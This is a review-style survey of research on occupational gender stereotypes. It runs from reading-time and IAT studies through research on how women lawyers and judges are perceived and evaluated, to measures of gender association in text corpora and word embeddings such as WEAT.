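Carreiras, Garnham and colleagues (1996), in *The Use of Stereotypical Gender Information in Constructing a Mental Model*, timed readers of English and Spanish. English readers took longer over a sentence when its pronoun clashed with the stereotype of a job mentioned in the sentence before. In Spanish, the article "el" or "la" before a job title shows whether the person is a man or a woman. Spanish readers slowed down when the article clashed with the stereotype, and the later pronoun caused no further difficulty. This suggests that people form an expectation about gender when they read the job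 title, before a pronoun prompts them to.

Kennison and Trofe (2003), in *Comprehending Pronouns*, asked people to rate several hundred nouns by gender, then used those rated strongly male or strongly female in a reading experiment. Participants pressed a key to bring up each small piece of text, so the researchers could see where they slowed down. Readers slowed just after a pronoun that clashed with the noun's rating, so one group's deliberate ratings predicted where another group would hesitate.

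People taking an IAT have to sort words as male or female throughout, which draws their attention to gender. In reading-time studies they only have to understand a text, so the results show something the IAT can't: people apply gender stereotypes in ordinary comprehension, without being asked to think about gender. Reading times also give a result for one job at a time, without a contrasting category.

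Hesitating at "she" after "engineer" doesn't mean that the reader thinks women make worse engineers. Researchers also can't convert the delay into the percentage of women that the reader expects, so they still need norm data to judge whether people's expectations are accurate.

### Whether the IAT measures stereotypes well

The IAT is too imprecise to classify individuals. One measure of its precision is internal consistency, the correlation between scores from different parts of the same test, which would be 1 if the test had no random error. Smeding found a correlation of 0.84 for the mathematics test but 0.59 for the reasoning test, and cites values from 0.55 to 0.60 for a web-based gender IAT.

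Scores on the reasoning test had a standard deviation of 0.32. If the test's reliability was 0.59, about 41% of the variance in scores was error, and the typical error in one student's score was 0.32 × √0.41, or about 0.2. A student whose true score was 0.5 could easily get 0.3 on one attempt and 0.7 on the next, so it would be unfair to tell the student or an employer what a single score meant.

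Defenders of the test reply that random errors cancel out in an average. The average for Smeding's 201 students has a standard error of only about 0.02. Zitelny and colleagues analysed 478,550 tests from Project Implicit and found that the yearly average D stayed between 0.34 and 0.38 from 2003 to 2013. Tang, Hehman and Chen (2024) write in *The Temporal and Directional Relationship Between Group-Level Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias* that group averages are also more closely related than individual scores to explicit attitudes and to behaviour. Some researchers think group averages measure something about a shared culture, while others think averaging only removes the noise from individual scores.

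The reply answers the objection about reliability and is a good reason to use the IAT for comparing large groups. But averaging removes only random error. If something other than a stereotype raises most people's scores, it raises the average too, and a larger sample will not remove that bias.

Critics also object that IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly. In 15 of 17 studies that Zitelny and colleagues reviewed, the implicit measure was more strongly related than the explicit measure to some outcome, such as achievement or career plans. Outperforming the explicit measures is a low standard, because they did so badly. In one dataset they reanalysed, the gap between people's mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, had a correlation of 0.19 with the IAT and 0.09 with the explicit measure. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

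Smaller studies have found stronger relationships, but not consistently. At Yale, men who associated mathematics more strongly with males tended to have better relative SAT scores (correlation 0.51), while the correlation among women (−0.16) could easily have been due to chance. In France, Smeding found that women in the humanities with stronger stereotypes tended to have lower grades (−0.45), but found no clear relationship in the other three groups. The students had taken these exams before they took the IAT, so their IAT scores did not forecast their results.

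Few of these outcomes concern how people treat others. WWEST's *Implicit Gender Stereotypes* describes a study of 263 professional engineers in which women felt less committed to their jobs than men did. The researchers suggest that associations between engineering and men could be part of the reason. But this outcome, too, is about how engineers feel about their own work. We would need different evidence to show that a manager with a high score is less likely to promote a woman.

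The most serious criticism of the gender-science IAT is that it may partly measure how much people like science. Zitelny and colleagues compared IAT scores with people's answers to several direct questions. The scores correlated most strongly with how much people preferred the subject stereotypically linked with their own sex (science for men, the liberal arts for women), with correlations of 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the year. The researchers had expected the strongest correlation to be with people's stated associations between science and men, but it was about 0.2. The correlation with the belief that men have more natural ability was never more than 0.12.

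A woman who loves literature may find it easy to use one key for female words and liberal arts words because she connects both with herself. She would get a positive score even if she had no opinion about other women. Her liking for literature could also explain why she did better on the verbal part of the SAT. When Zitelny and colleagues took liking into account, neither the IAT nor the explicit measure was significantly related to the SAT gap. The IAT's apparent advantage may therefore have come from its sensitivity to personal preference, not from a hidden influence of stereotypes.

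Preference can explain only part of the results. Even the highest correlation, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people. In Smyth and Nosek's data, women in biology, engineering and the physical sciences were faster with the stereotypical pairing, as were men in the humanities. If the test measured only liking, women who had chosen science should have been faster when science and female shared a key.

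The criticism is more serious for comparisons between groups whose members like different subjects. Women in engineering probably like science more than women in the humanities do, so their lower IAT scores may reflect weaker stereotypes, different tastes, or both. This doubt applies to Smeding's results and to the differences between fields in Project Implicit's data.

### Change over time

*Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site* (Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald, 2002) describes the website's earliest data, collected from 1998 to 2000, which already showed the association between science and men. Charlesworth and Banaji later examined how the association changed between 2007 and 2018, using 1.4 million tests, some of which measured associations of men with careers and women with family. The implicit association of science with men and the arts with women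 fell by 17% over the period, and the explicit association fell by 14%.

If the average D began near 0.36, a fall of 17% would be about 0.06. A change that small is impossible to detect in one person, but it is clear in an average of hundreds of thousands of scores. A fall of this size is consistent with the nearly constant averages up to 2013, because at a steady pace only about half of it would have happened by then.

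Visitors to the website are volunteers, and those in 2018 may have differed from those in 2007. In an essay for SPSP, Charlesworth writes that the decline occurred in nearly every demographic group and in more than 80% of countries, so a change in the mix of ages or political views among visitors is unlikely to explain it. But women's scores could have fallen because more women came to like science over these years, as well as because stereotypes weakened.

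Charlesworth estimates that at past rates the implicit science association would take at least 37 years to reach neutrality. The figure depends heavily on the statistical model, since extending a fall of 17% every twelve years in a straight line gives nearly 60 years. Both figures assume that the pace stays the same, which is not guaranteed.

Tang and colleagues report a further problem with the explicit trend. The average explicit score dropped abruptly by two standard deviations in 2016, most likely because the website changed the format of its questions. They used only data from before the change, collected from 291,164 Americans, to study whether implicit or explicit associations change first. After months in which the average explicit association was lower, the average implicit association tended to be lower too, and lower implicit averages also tended to be followed by lower explicit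 ones.

Tang and colleagues interpret this as explicit beliefs and implicit associations influencing each other. But different people took the test each month, so the data don't show that a person's explicit beliefs later changed their own implicit associations. News coverage or a change in who visited the site could have shifted both averages, although the researchers adjusted for visitors' age, education, politics and gender.

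## Studies of lawyers, judges and paralegals

There is much less research on gender stereotypes about legal jobs than about science. Hundreds of thousands of people have taken the gender-science IAT, while the main IAT study of judges and paralegals reports results from 50 students. Judges have rarely taken any IAT, and Ash (2024), in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary*, knew of only two papers that had collected their scores. Most other studies look at how people treat women who are already lawyers. That treatment may depend on a stereotype of lawyers, on stereotypes of women in general, or on both.

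### Judges and paralegals on the IAT

Levinson and Young recruited 55 students in the library of the University of Hawai'i law school. They dropped five who had lived outside the United States for more than ten years, which left 24 men and 26 women. The students sorted first names, such as "Brandon" and "Emily", together with words associated with judges and paralegals. The judge words included "Preside", "Opinion" and "Robes", and the paralegal words included "Filing", "Answer Phone" and "Helper".

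The students took 822 milliseconds on average when judges shared a key with men, and 1,035 when judges shared a key with women. The average D was 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.36. If the scores were normally distributed, about 70% of the students were faster with the stereotypical pairing. On a second, well-established IAT, the same students linked men with careers and women with the home more strongly than they had linked men with judges (0.33).

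The two scores had a correlation of only 0.33, so many students who strongly linked men with careers did not strongly link men with judges. Neither score was related to the students' answers on a sexism questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether discrimination against women was still a problem in the United States.

The students' association of judges with men had some basis in fact. Levinson and Young cite figures from around 2010 in which women were 25% of federal district judges, 29% of federal appeals judges and 26% of state judges.

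But the study cannot show whether the students thought of judges as men. An IAT score is relative, so a student who strongly linked paralegals with women, but judges with neither sex, would also have sorted faster when judges and men shared a key. The single-category test that Sinclair and colleagues used at Lund would avoid this problem because it doesn't compare one job with another.

The choice of words makes the score even harder to interpret. In any office, "Helper" and "Answer Phone" describe subordinate work, and "Make Decision", one of the judge words, describes authority. Students who linked men with authority and women with assistance could have got the same scores without having any particular idea about courts. Comparing judges with another high-status job would separate the two explanations better. The test also had no words for lawyers, so it didn't measure whether people think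 of lawyers as men.

The scores also depended on what the students had just read. They took the IATs last, after several other tasks, including choosing between two résumés. Students who had seen a woman's name on a résumé with an international focus and a man's name on one with a business focus had significantly lower scores on both IATs. The average score might well have been different with other résumés.

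### What the students did with real choices

Levinson and Young also tested whether the associations affected decisions. In the hiring task, students played the partner in charge of hiring at a firm of about 20 partners and chose a summer associate, a law student hired for the summer. The candidates were named Ashley and David, and the researchers varied which name went with which résumé. Thirty-one students chose Ashley and 19 chose David. This is evidence against a strong preference for men, but it doesn't prove a preference for women, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight if all 50 students had chosen by coin toss. IAT scores did not predict whom a student chose.

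In a budget exercise, the students did not cut the women's organization disproportionately. Asked to reduce the funds of six student organizations by about 20% in total, they cut the Women Lawyers Association by 20%, the Public Interest Law Association by 15% and the Law and Business Society by 25%.

In a third task, the students said which traits appellate judges should have. This task measured prescriptive beliefs, whereas the IAT measured associations. On average, the students gave equal importance to masculine traits, such as "firm" and "competitive", and feminine ones, such as "empathic" and "compassionate", even though they were quicker to pair judges with men in the IAT.

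IAT scores predicted responses only in this task. Men who linked judges more strongly with men gave more weight to masculine traits, as the researchers had expected. But men who linked careers more strongly with men gave more weight to feminine traits, and this relationship was about twice as steep. Among women, both relationships were reversed and much weaker. Levinson and Young acknowledge that the results are difficult to interpret. The sample included 24 men and 26 women, so a few unusual students could have produced these results.

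The even-handed decisions are also open to doubt. Each student saw one man's résumé and one woman's, which may have given away the purpose of the study. The two experimenters were women in their second year at the same school, when students usually apply for summer jobs, and the participants may have wanted to please them. Contact with successful women can temporarily weaken implicit associations, so the experimenters' sex probably didn't cause the judge–male score and may have lowered it.

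Levinson and Young had predicted equal hiring because they thought discrimination in law begins at levels well above a summer job. Testing that idea would require people who hire senior lawyers to judge senior lawyers' résumés.

### Lawyers who are taken for staff

Everyday mistakes in courthouses about who is a lawyer are more direct evidence. *'Never the Attorney'* (Dumas and Moyer, 2025) cites a survey of about 1,300 lawyers with at least 15 years of experience, in which 82% of the women and none of the men said that people had mistaken them for nonlawyer employees. In a separate 2018 survey, more than half of the women of colour said that people had taken them for custodial, administrative or courtroom staff, compared with 7% of white men.

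People could make such mistakes simply because most legal support staff are women. But a woman who is either a lawyer or a paralegal is still slightly more likely to be a lawyer, so the employment figures for those two occupations don't quite justify guessing that she is a paralegal. Including secretaries and court reporters could change the odds. Employment figures can't explain why people persist in the mistake when they have better evidence.

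Dumas and Moyer held focus groups with 13 women lawyers. One of them, a Black woman, described sitting in a jury box that attorneys were using for small hearings. She was wearing a suit, had a briefcase and was discussing a case with the opposing lawyer when a bailiff told her that only attorneys could sit there. White women in the groups said people had mistaken them for secretaries or social workers.

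Race matters too. One Black participant said that people listened to a Black male friend as if he were a "unicorn", but asked her whether she wanted to check with her supervisor. We can't estimate how common these experiences are from thirteen volunteers, and lawyers who have had them may be more likely to answer surveys about them. But a gap between 82% and zero is too large to be explained by who replied.

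The mistakes could still come from either the belief that lawyers are men or the belief that women in courthouses are staff, since a bailiff who holds either one will stop the same woman. The judge–paralegal IAT has the same ambiguity, which is one reason ratings of single job titles remain useful.

Some researchers have taken the male stereotype of lawyers for granted. Levinson and Young describe a memory experiment by Lenton and colleagues. Some participants saw a list that included stereotypically male roles, such as lawyer and soldier, and others saw one with stereotypically female roles, such as secretary and nurse. Participants later falsely remembered stereotypical roles that had not been on the list. Because the false memories came from whole lists, they can't show how strongly people associate "lawyer" alone with men. Kang and colleagues, who studied stereotypes of white and Asian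 American litigators, left women out of their experiment because earlier evidence suggested that people expect lawyers to be men.

### How people evaluate women lawyers

Even a woman whom everyone recognizes as a lawyer may be judged by a standard built around men. *Inconsistent evaluations may affect promotion of women in law firms* (Biernat, Tocci and Williams, 2011) examines this in the performance reviews of 234 junior lawyers, 35% of them women, at a Wall Street firm. Senior lawyers, most of them men, gave each junior lawyer numerical ratings, which mattered for promotion, and about a page of comments.

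Male lawyers received higher numerical ratings than female lawyers, but coders who didn't know the lawyers' sex found the comments equally favourable, and women received more words such as "excellent" and "stellar". Men who received more of these words also had higher ratings, but among women the two were unrelated.

One explanation is that reviewers wrote kind comments to soften the effect of low ratings. According to ABA Journal's *Study Finds Disconnect Between Numbers and Narratives in Associate Job Reviews*, the researchers doubted this because the junior lawyers had no direct access to the comments. Another explanation is that reviewers expected less of women, so that "excellent" meant excellent for a woman. A third is that the men were better lawyers. In a passage reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *Gender Bias Found In Evaluations At Wall Street Law Firm* (2011), the researchers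 reply that better performance should have shown up in the comments too. They add that even among the lawyers who received the most written praise, men had higher numerical ratings.

This argument is good but incomplete, because the numerical ratings could reflect something reviewers seldom wrote about, such as hours worked. Such a factor would less easily explain why reviewers who called a lawyer cold gave lower ratings if the lawyer was a woman. That pattern seems to reflect a prescriptive belief that women should be warm.

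The study's most quoted result is that men were three times as likely as women to receive the ratings needed for partnership. About 14% of men and 5% of women had ratings above 4.5 out of 5, or roughly 21 men and four women. If two more women had scored that high, the ratio would have fallen to about two. The study is good evidence of a double standard at one firm, but it can't reliably show how large the double standard is elsewhere.

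In a study of more than 700 law firms, summarized by Levinson and Young, Gorman counted the masculine traits (such as "assertive") and feminine traits (such as "cooperative") in each firm's published hiring criteria. Each additional masculine trait was associated with about a 5% drop in a woman's chance of being hired. Feminine traits were associated with more hiring of women at entry level, but not among experienced lawyers. Firms that preferred men for other reasons may also have written more masculine criteria, so the wording may not be the cause. The results suggest that firms differ in how masculine they think a lawyer should be, and that their ideal becomes more masculine with seniority.

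### Anger in the courtroom

Trial lawyers are often advised to show anger, an emotion people accept more readily in men. *Closing with emotion* (Salerno, Phalen and colleagues, 2018) tested how this advice works for women. Participants watched a man or a woman deliver the same closing argument in a neutral or an angry tone and said how likely they would be to hire that lawyer. Harvard Kennedy School's *Closing with Emotion* adds that the case was a gruesome murder, which gave the lawyers an obvious reason to be angry, and that the actors rehearsed to match each other's level of emotion.

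Anger made men seem more effective and women less effective. Participants justified hiring the angry man by citing his conviction and power, and rejecting the angry woman by calling her shrill or obnoxious. The first two experiments used only one actor of each sex, so participants might have been reacting to those two individuals. The third used three men and three women and produced the same pattern.

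Salerno says in ASU News' *Justice not blind to gender bias* (2018) that people expect a good attorney to show "traditionally male characteristics in court". That may be true, but Salerno and Phalen's experiments in *Traditional Gender Roles and Backlash Against Female Attorneys Expressing Anger in Court* didn't test it. They didn't compare angry attorneys with angry people in other jobs, and earlier research outside law had already found that anger raises men's influence and lowers women's. The penalty for angry female attorneys may therefore come from beliefs about women in general rather than beliefs about lawyers. Salerno and Phalen acknowledge that their experiments did not explain why people reacted so differently to angry men and angry women.

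A later experiment found no such penalty. Choi, Nuñez and Wilkowski had 455 people eligible for jury service listen to a male or female prosecutor's closing statement and then give a verdict. Regardless of the prosecutor's sex, anger that sounded authentic made listeners angry themselves and made the prosecutor seem more competent, and both effects raised the odds of a guilty verdict.

Both results may be right, since Salerno and colleagues showed videos and asked about hiring, while Choi and colleagues played audio and asked about guilt. A juror might dislike an angry woman and still be convinced by her. With about 75 people in each of six groups, Choi and colleagues could have missed a small difference. Still, their experiment is closer to what a jury does, which is a strong reason not to assume that women lose cases by showing anger. A 2025 article in Law360 also warns against generalizing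 from criminal trials to civil ones, and notes that the type of case can affect whether a lawyer's sex matters.

Kennedy, McDonnell and Stephens (2016) found that in real disciplinary decisions, women lawyers received harsher punishments than men for breaking the American Bar Association's ethical rules, after accounting for other factors. In a related experiment, people held women to a stricter ethical standard than men in an identical professional role. This is again a prescriptive belief about women, and it would apply to a woman accountant as much as to a woman lawyer.

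A lawyer's job title can also affect how people rate her. In Italian, a woman lawyer can use the masculine title "avvocato", which is more common, or the feminine "avvocata". In *The cost of a vowel*, Burlacu, Cappelletti and colleagues (2024) showed 227 professionals realistic profiles of lawyers, varied the title, and asked how likely they would be to contact each lawyer about a legal problem. Women with the feminine title were rated 0.36 points lower out of 10 than women with the masculine one, mainly because women respondents rated them lower. A real lawyer could lose clients because of this difference. But the comparison is between women with different titles, and some respondents may have found "avvocata" unusual or political without thinking that women make worse lawyers.

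### Which legal jobs people see as male

Among legal jobs, the evidence of a male stereotype is strongest for judges. Students in all seven languages studied by Misersky and colleagues thought that most judges were men. Levinson and Young's IAT result is consistent with this, although the test can't separate judges from paralegals. But both sets of data are more than ten years old, and women now hold about half of judicial jobs in the US employment figures, which also count magistrates and other judicial workers. It is unknown whether people's picture of a judge has changed to match.

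The word "lawyer" has at most a mild male association. The same raters estimated that women make up slightly less than half of lawyers, which is close to the current US figure. That figure has risen since they answered, so raters today might well consider the word neutral. The main evidence that people still picture lawyers as men comes from surveys in which women lawyers report being mistaken for staff, but these mistakes may reflect how people see women in a courthouse as much as how they see lawyers.

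The IAT, the courthouse mistakes and the makeup of the workforce all point towards a female stereotype of paralegals, but the large rating study left out the word "paralegal". In the simplest missing study, people would estimate the share of women among paralegals, lawyers, judges and law-firm partners on the same scale. Partners are particularly worth including because the results on hiring and promotion suggest that people see senior law-firm work as more masculine than junior work, but those studies measured decisions about individual lawyers rather than how people picture a partner.

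Gender stereotypes may differ as much between legal specialties as between ranks. In *A Tale of Two Lawyers*, Kolmstetter (2021) reports two studies of gender stereotypes about fields such as family law and criminal defence, and concludes that these stereotypes may contribute to prejudiced judgments of the men and women who practise in those fields. The published abstract gives no figures and does not identify which fields people saw as male. If the stereotypes are strong, the average rating of "lawyer" could look neutral because people were averaging a female divorce lawyer and a male criminal defence lawyer.

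## Gender associations of occupation words in text

Researchers can also look for occupational gender stereotypes without recruiting participants, by measuring whether words such as "engineer" and "lawyer" tend to go with male or female words in a corpus, a large collection of text. A corpus can contain the writing of millions of people who didn't know that anyone would study it, so they had no reason to adjust what they wrote for a researcher. But an association in text is hard to interpret, because writers choose what to mention and write about some people far more than others.

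### Counting which words occur together

The simplest way to measure a job title's gender association is to count how often male and female words, such as "he" and "she", occur near it, for example within ten words. These counts need a correction because male and female words aren't equally common. Suppose "lawyer" occurs 600 times near male words and 200 times near female words, but the corpus has three times as much text around male words. "Lawyer" then makes up the same proportion of the text around each, so it has no particular association with men. The corrected figure therefore doesn't measure how often a reader would see "lawyer" near male words, which in this corpus is still three times as often as near female words.

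Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, build the correction into their measure. For "nurse", it is:

association = log (proportion of words near female words that are "nurse" ÷ proportion of words near male words that are "nurse")

A score of zero means a word is not associated with either gender. In English Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.316, which is the natural logarithm of 3.73, so the word was 3.73 times as common near female words as near male ones.

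This measure also has a margin of error that depends mostly on the two counts. For the invented "lawyer" counts, the standard error is √(1/600 + 1/200), or about 0.08. The ratio is 1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 1.17, so these counts would rule out a strong association but not a weak one.

Phrase counts can mislead when writers leave out what readers take for granted. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", so counting only these phrases would suggest that most nurses are men.

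In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) counted phrases describing workers as male or female for 37 occupations in Wikipedia and a collection of Reddit comments. Reddit users described nurses as male 24,441 times and as female 11,889 times. Wikipedia editors described lawyers as female 1,507 times and as male 252 times, although most American lawyers are men.

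People mention a banana's colour when it is blue but not when it is yellow. If gender worked the same way, writers would mention a worker's gender most when it was unusual for the job. Ju and colleagues found almost no correlation between how uneven an occupation's gender split was and how often writers mentioned gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 in Wikipedia). On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for occupations with more women, with a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers concluded that people see jobs dominated by women as more gendered, and that surprise has little effect on how often writers mention gender.

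Their own counts give some reason to doubt the second part. Women were 3.5% of American carpenters but 41% of the carpenters whose gender Reddit users mentioned. If the carpenters discussed on Reddit resembled those in the workforce, users were about 19 times as likely to mention a carpenter's gender if the carpenter was a woman. By the same calculation, they were about 15 times as likely to mention a nurse's gender if the nurse was a man. The overall correlation can miss this effect because an occupation has few workers of the less common gender, so mentions of their gender would be few even if writers always included it.

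Pronouns avoid much of this problem, because writers use "she" or "he" whether or not the person's gender is surprising. Valentini and colleagues included pronouns among their male and female words, which helps explain why "nurse" was associated with female words in their count.

### From counts to word embeddings

Most research on gender in text uses word embeddings. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers, based on the words that occur near it. One common method, skip-gram, adjusts the vectors to predict which words occur near each other in the corpus. Another, GloVe, counts how often each pair of words occurs together and finds vectors that reproduce those counts as closely as possible.

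In a word embedding, words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, even if they rarely occur together. For example, "Toronto" and "Melbourne" are close because people write similar things about both cities. Similarly, "nurse" can be close to "she" because both often occur near words such as "caring" or "children". An embedding can therefore pick up an association that a count of "she" near "nurse" would miss.

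These indirect links can also make an association stronger in an embedding than in the counts from the text. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared gender associations in Wikipedia's text with those in an embedding of it. On their scale, where negative scores are female, "nurse" went from −0.19 in the text to −1.05 in the embedding, and "architect" shifted from female (−0.06) to male (0.16). The average strength of the association rose from 0.25 to 0.45 for 68 stereotyped words but did not change for 200 neutral words.

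This is amplification, meaning that the output has a larger gender skew than the data it is compared with. The exact sizes are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate two constants to put the text and the embedding on the same scale. But the association for "nurse" grew more than fivefold, so a strong association in an embedding doesn't mean the words often occur together in the text.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

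Researchers usually measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, they multiply the vectors' matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

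Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used cosines to adapt the IAT to text. In their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a word's association is its average similarity to a set of male words minus its average similarity to a set of female words:

s(word) = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words

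The full test compares two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words:

effect size = (average s for X − average s for Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across all the words in X and Y

In a made-up example with vectors of two numbers each, "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1), and these are the only male and female words. "Engineer" is (4, 3), so its length is √(4² + 3²), or 5. Its cosine is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80, with "he" and 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, with "she", so its association is 0.80 − 0.60, or 0.20 towards male.

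| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lawyer | (21, 20) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Nurse | (5, 12) | 0.38 | 0.92 | −0.54 |
| Secretary | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The associations for "engineer" and "lawyer" average 0.12, and those for "nurse" and "secretary" average −0.37, a difference of 0.49. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of all four associations, 0.32, gives an effect size of about 1.5. The standard deviation is calculated with the sample formula, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies.

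That is a large effect, although "lawyer" is almost neutral in this example. An effect size compares two sets of words, so it can't show that every word in a set is male or female. It also doesn't show how strong the associations are. If all four associations were a tenth as large, the difference and the standard deviation would be too, so the effect size would still be 1.5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues show that the effect size can be very misleading when the word sets are very small. If each target set has only one word, the standard deviation depends only on the difference between the two words. The effect size is then always 2 or −2 (about 1.4 or −1.4 with the sample standard deviation), however similar the words are. In their embedding, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the gender words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results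 had the maximum effect size and counted as statistically significant.

Caliskan and colleagues used eight words in each set in their gender tests, so this example doesn't overturn those results. But the problem it shows would be serious for a WEAT that compared only "lawyer" with "paralegal". For a single job title, the association s is more informative than the effect size.

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes WEAT as arguably the most popular test of bias in embeddings. But according to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), scores like WEAT's don't correlate with bias in the programs that use the embeddings. A WEAT result is therefore evidence about the embedding and its corpus, and we would need a separate test to learn how a program treats women engineers.

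### Results for academic subjects and occupations

Caliskan and her co-authors took their words from earlier IATs and used a GloVe embedding of web pages containing 840 billion words. Their earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives the detailed results.

Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (effect size 1.81, out of a maximum of 2). Male words were closer to mathematics and female words to the arts (1.06). In a similar test, male words were closer to science and female words to the arts (1.24). The science words included "physics", "chemistry" and "NASA", and the arts words included "poetry", "dance" and "Shakespeare".

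To check whether chance could explain these results, the researchers compared the actual sets with other ways of dividing the same words. Sixteen words can form two sets of eight in 12,870 ways. For mathematics and science, only about 1% of these divisions produced a larger difference than the real one (a p-value of about 0.01), so the difference is unlikely to come from an arbitrary grouping of these words. Other words for mathematics or the arts might still give a different result.

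The WEAT effect size for career and family was much larger than the 0.72 found in the IAT it replicated. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers, because the standard deviation measures variation among people in the IAT and among words in WEAT. The larger effect size therefore doesn't mean that web pages are more stereotyped than people.

Like the IAT, the embedding test measures relative association, so it can't separate a link between science and men from one between the arts and women.

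The researchers gave each of 50 occupation words an embedding score and compared it with the percentage of women in that job in 2015, according to US employment statistics. The occupations included "engineer", "programmer", "chemist", "lawyer" and "paralegal". The correlation between scores and percentages was 0.90, so the scores could account for about 81% of the variation in women's share of these jobs.

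This is strong evidence that ordinary text contains information about who does which job. It doesn't show whether text exaggerates the differences, because the scores aren't percentages. If students estimate that 24% of engineers are women, we can check whether their estimate is too high or too low. An embedding score for "engineer" can't be checked this way until someone fits a line relating the scores to employment figures, and fitting the line removes any overall exaggeration.

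We also can't tell from a high correlation with the workforce whether the text reflects the workforce or people's beliefs about it. Students' estimates follow employment figures closely too, so text that reflected only beliefs would still correlate with the workforce.

### Why other studies find weaker correlations

Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, repeated the occupation test for the UK. They compared the gender associations of 62 occupations in an embedding trained on Wikipedia and news reports with official figures for those occupations. The correlation was 0.57, which would account for about a third of the variation.

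Valentini and colleagues also found a weaker correlation, 0.71 with both skip-gram and GloVe, when they repeated the original test with US employment figures and Wikipedia as the corpus. Changing the corpus and training new embeddings was enough to lower the correlation substantially without changing the country, so the gap may not be due to comparing international text with British employment figures.

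| Study | Text | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Web pages | US labour shares | 0.90 |
| Valentini and colleagues | Wikipedia | US labour shares | 0.71 |
| Sutton and colleagues | Wikipedia and news | UK labour shares | 0.57 |

Double meanings probably explain some of the errors. In Sutton and colleagues' results, "engineer" was among the most male occupations, as expected, but so was "secretary". Most office secretaries are women, but news reports often use the word for a secretary of state or a company secretary. This kind of embedding gives each word a single vector, which combines all its meanings.

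The names of legal jobs can also be ambiguous. "Judge" is also a verb, and people judge contests and each other as well as court cases. Many legal jobs have multi-word names, such as "law clerk" and "legal assistant", but the GloVe embedding that Caliskan and her co-authors used had no vectors for phrases. They shortened names where they could, for example by replacing "chemical engineer" with "engineer". This makes it impossible to compare branches of engineering with very different shares of women.

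The choice of word list also matters, because a result from a few names may not hold for names in general. Sutton and colleagues first repeated the career–family test with the original eight names for each sex and found a clear gap. When they used a much longer list of baby names, the difference between men's and women's names was minor. The original names, such as "John" and "Amy", may be unusually good examples, or the longer list may include many rare names with unreliable vectors.

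Another possible source of error is word frequency. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) shuffled the words of a corpus at random, which removes any real link between jobs and gender. Common words still tended to look male in both skip-gram and GloVe embeddings, and rare words tended to look female in GloVe. In Ju and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia, "lawyer" occurs about 40 times as often as "hairdresser", so some of the apparent gender difference between them could come from frequency alone.

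The frequency of the gender words also affects the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a word with no gender association in the text scores zero only if the male and female words are equally common. They note that this often causes little trouble for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which occur about equally often in most corpora. The risk of a misleading score is greater in text that is mostly about men.

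However, frequency is unlikely to explain the whole link with employment. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found no clear frequency effect in the counting measure, yet its correlation with labour shares was 0.69, almost the same as for the embeddings. The correlation rose to 0.79 when Valentini and colleagues gave less weight to occupations with uncertain scores. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) reports similar results for the best counting measure (0.58) and GloVe (0.61) on one set of US labour data. On another set, counting did better (0.64 against 0.51).

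Counting methods and embeddings have different weaknesses but lead to similar conclusions, which makes the general pattern more credible. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) also found that older text-based gender statistics correlated with US employment data.

Results for individual words need more caution, partly because the employment figures go out of date. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) lists women as 34.5% of lawyers, compared with 42.9% in the 2025 figures. The difference hardly affects a correlation across 50 occupations, but it matters when asking whether text makes lawyers seem more male than they are. The text also covers many years, and *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) shows that gender associations in text change over time.

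### Crowd ratings and analogies

Few of these studies compare embeddings with what people believe. Bolukbasi and colleagues did so by having ten American crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral.

The researchers then placed the occupations on a line from "she" to "he" in a word embedding trained on Google News. The occupations nearest the "she" end included "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and those nearest the "he" end included "maestro", "philosopher" and "architect". The embedding's ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings.

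That is much lower than the 0.90 for employment figures, but the two studies used different lists of occupations, corpora and kinds of correlation. With only ten workers and three possible answers, many occupations would also have had similar ratings, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. The gap therefore may not mean that text follows the workforce more closely than it follows stereotypes. A fair test would compare one embedding with both employment figures and good norm data for the same jobs.

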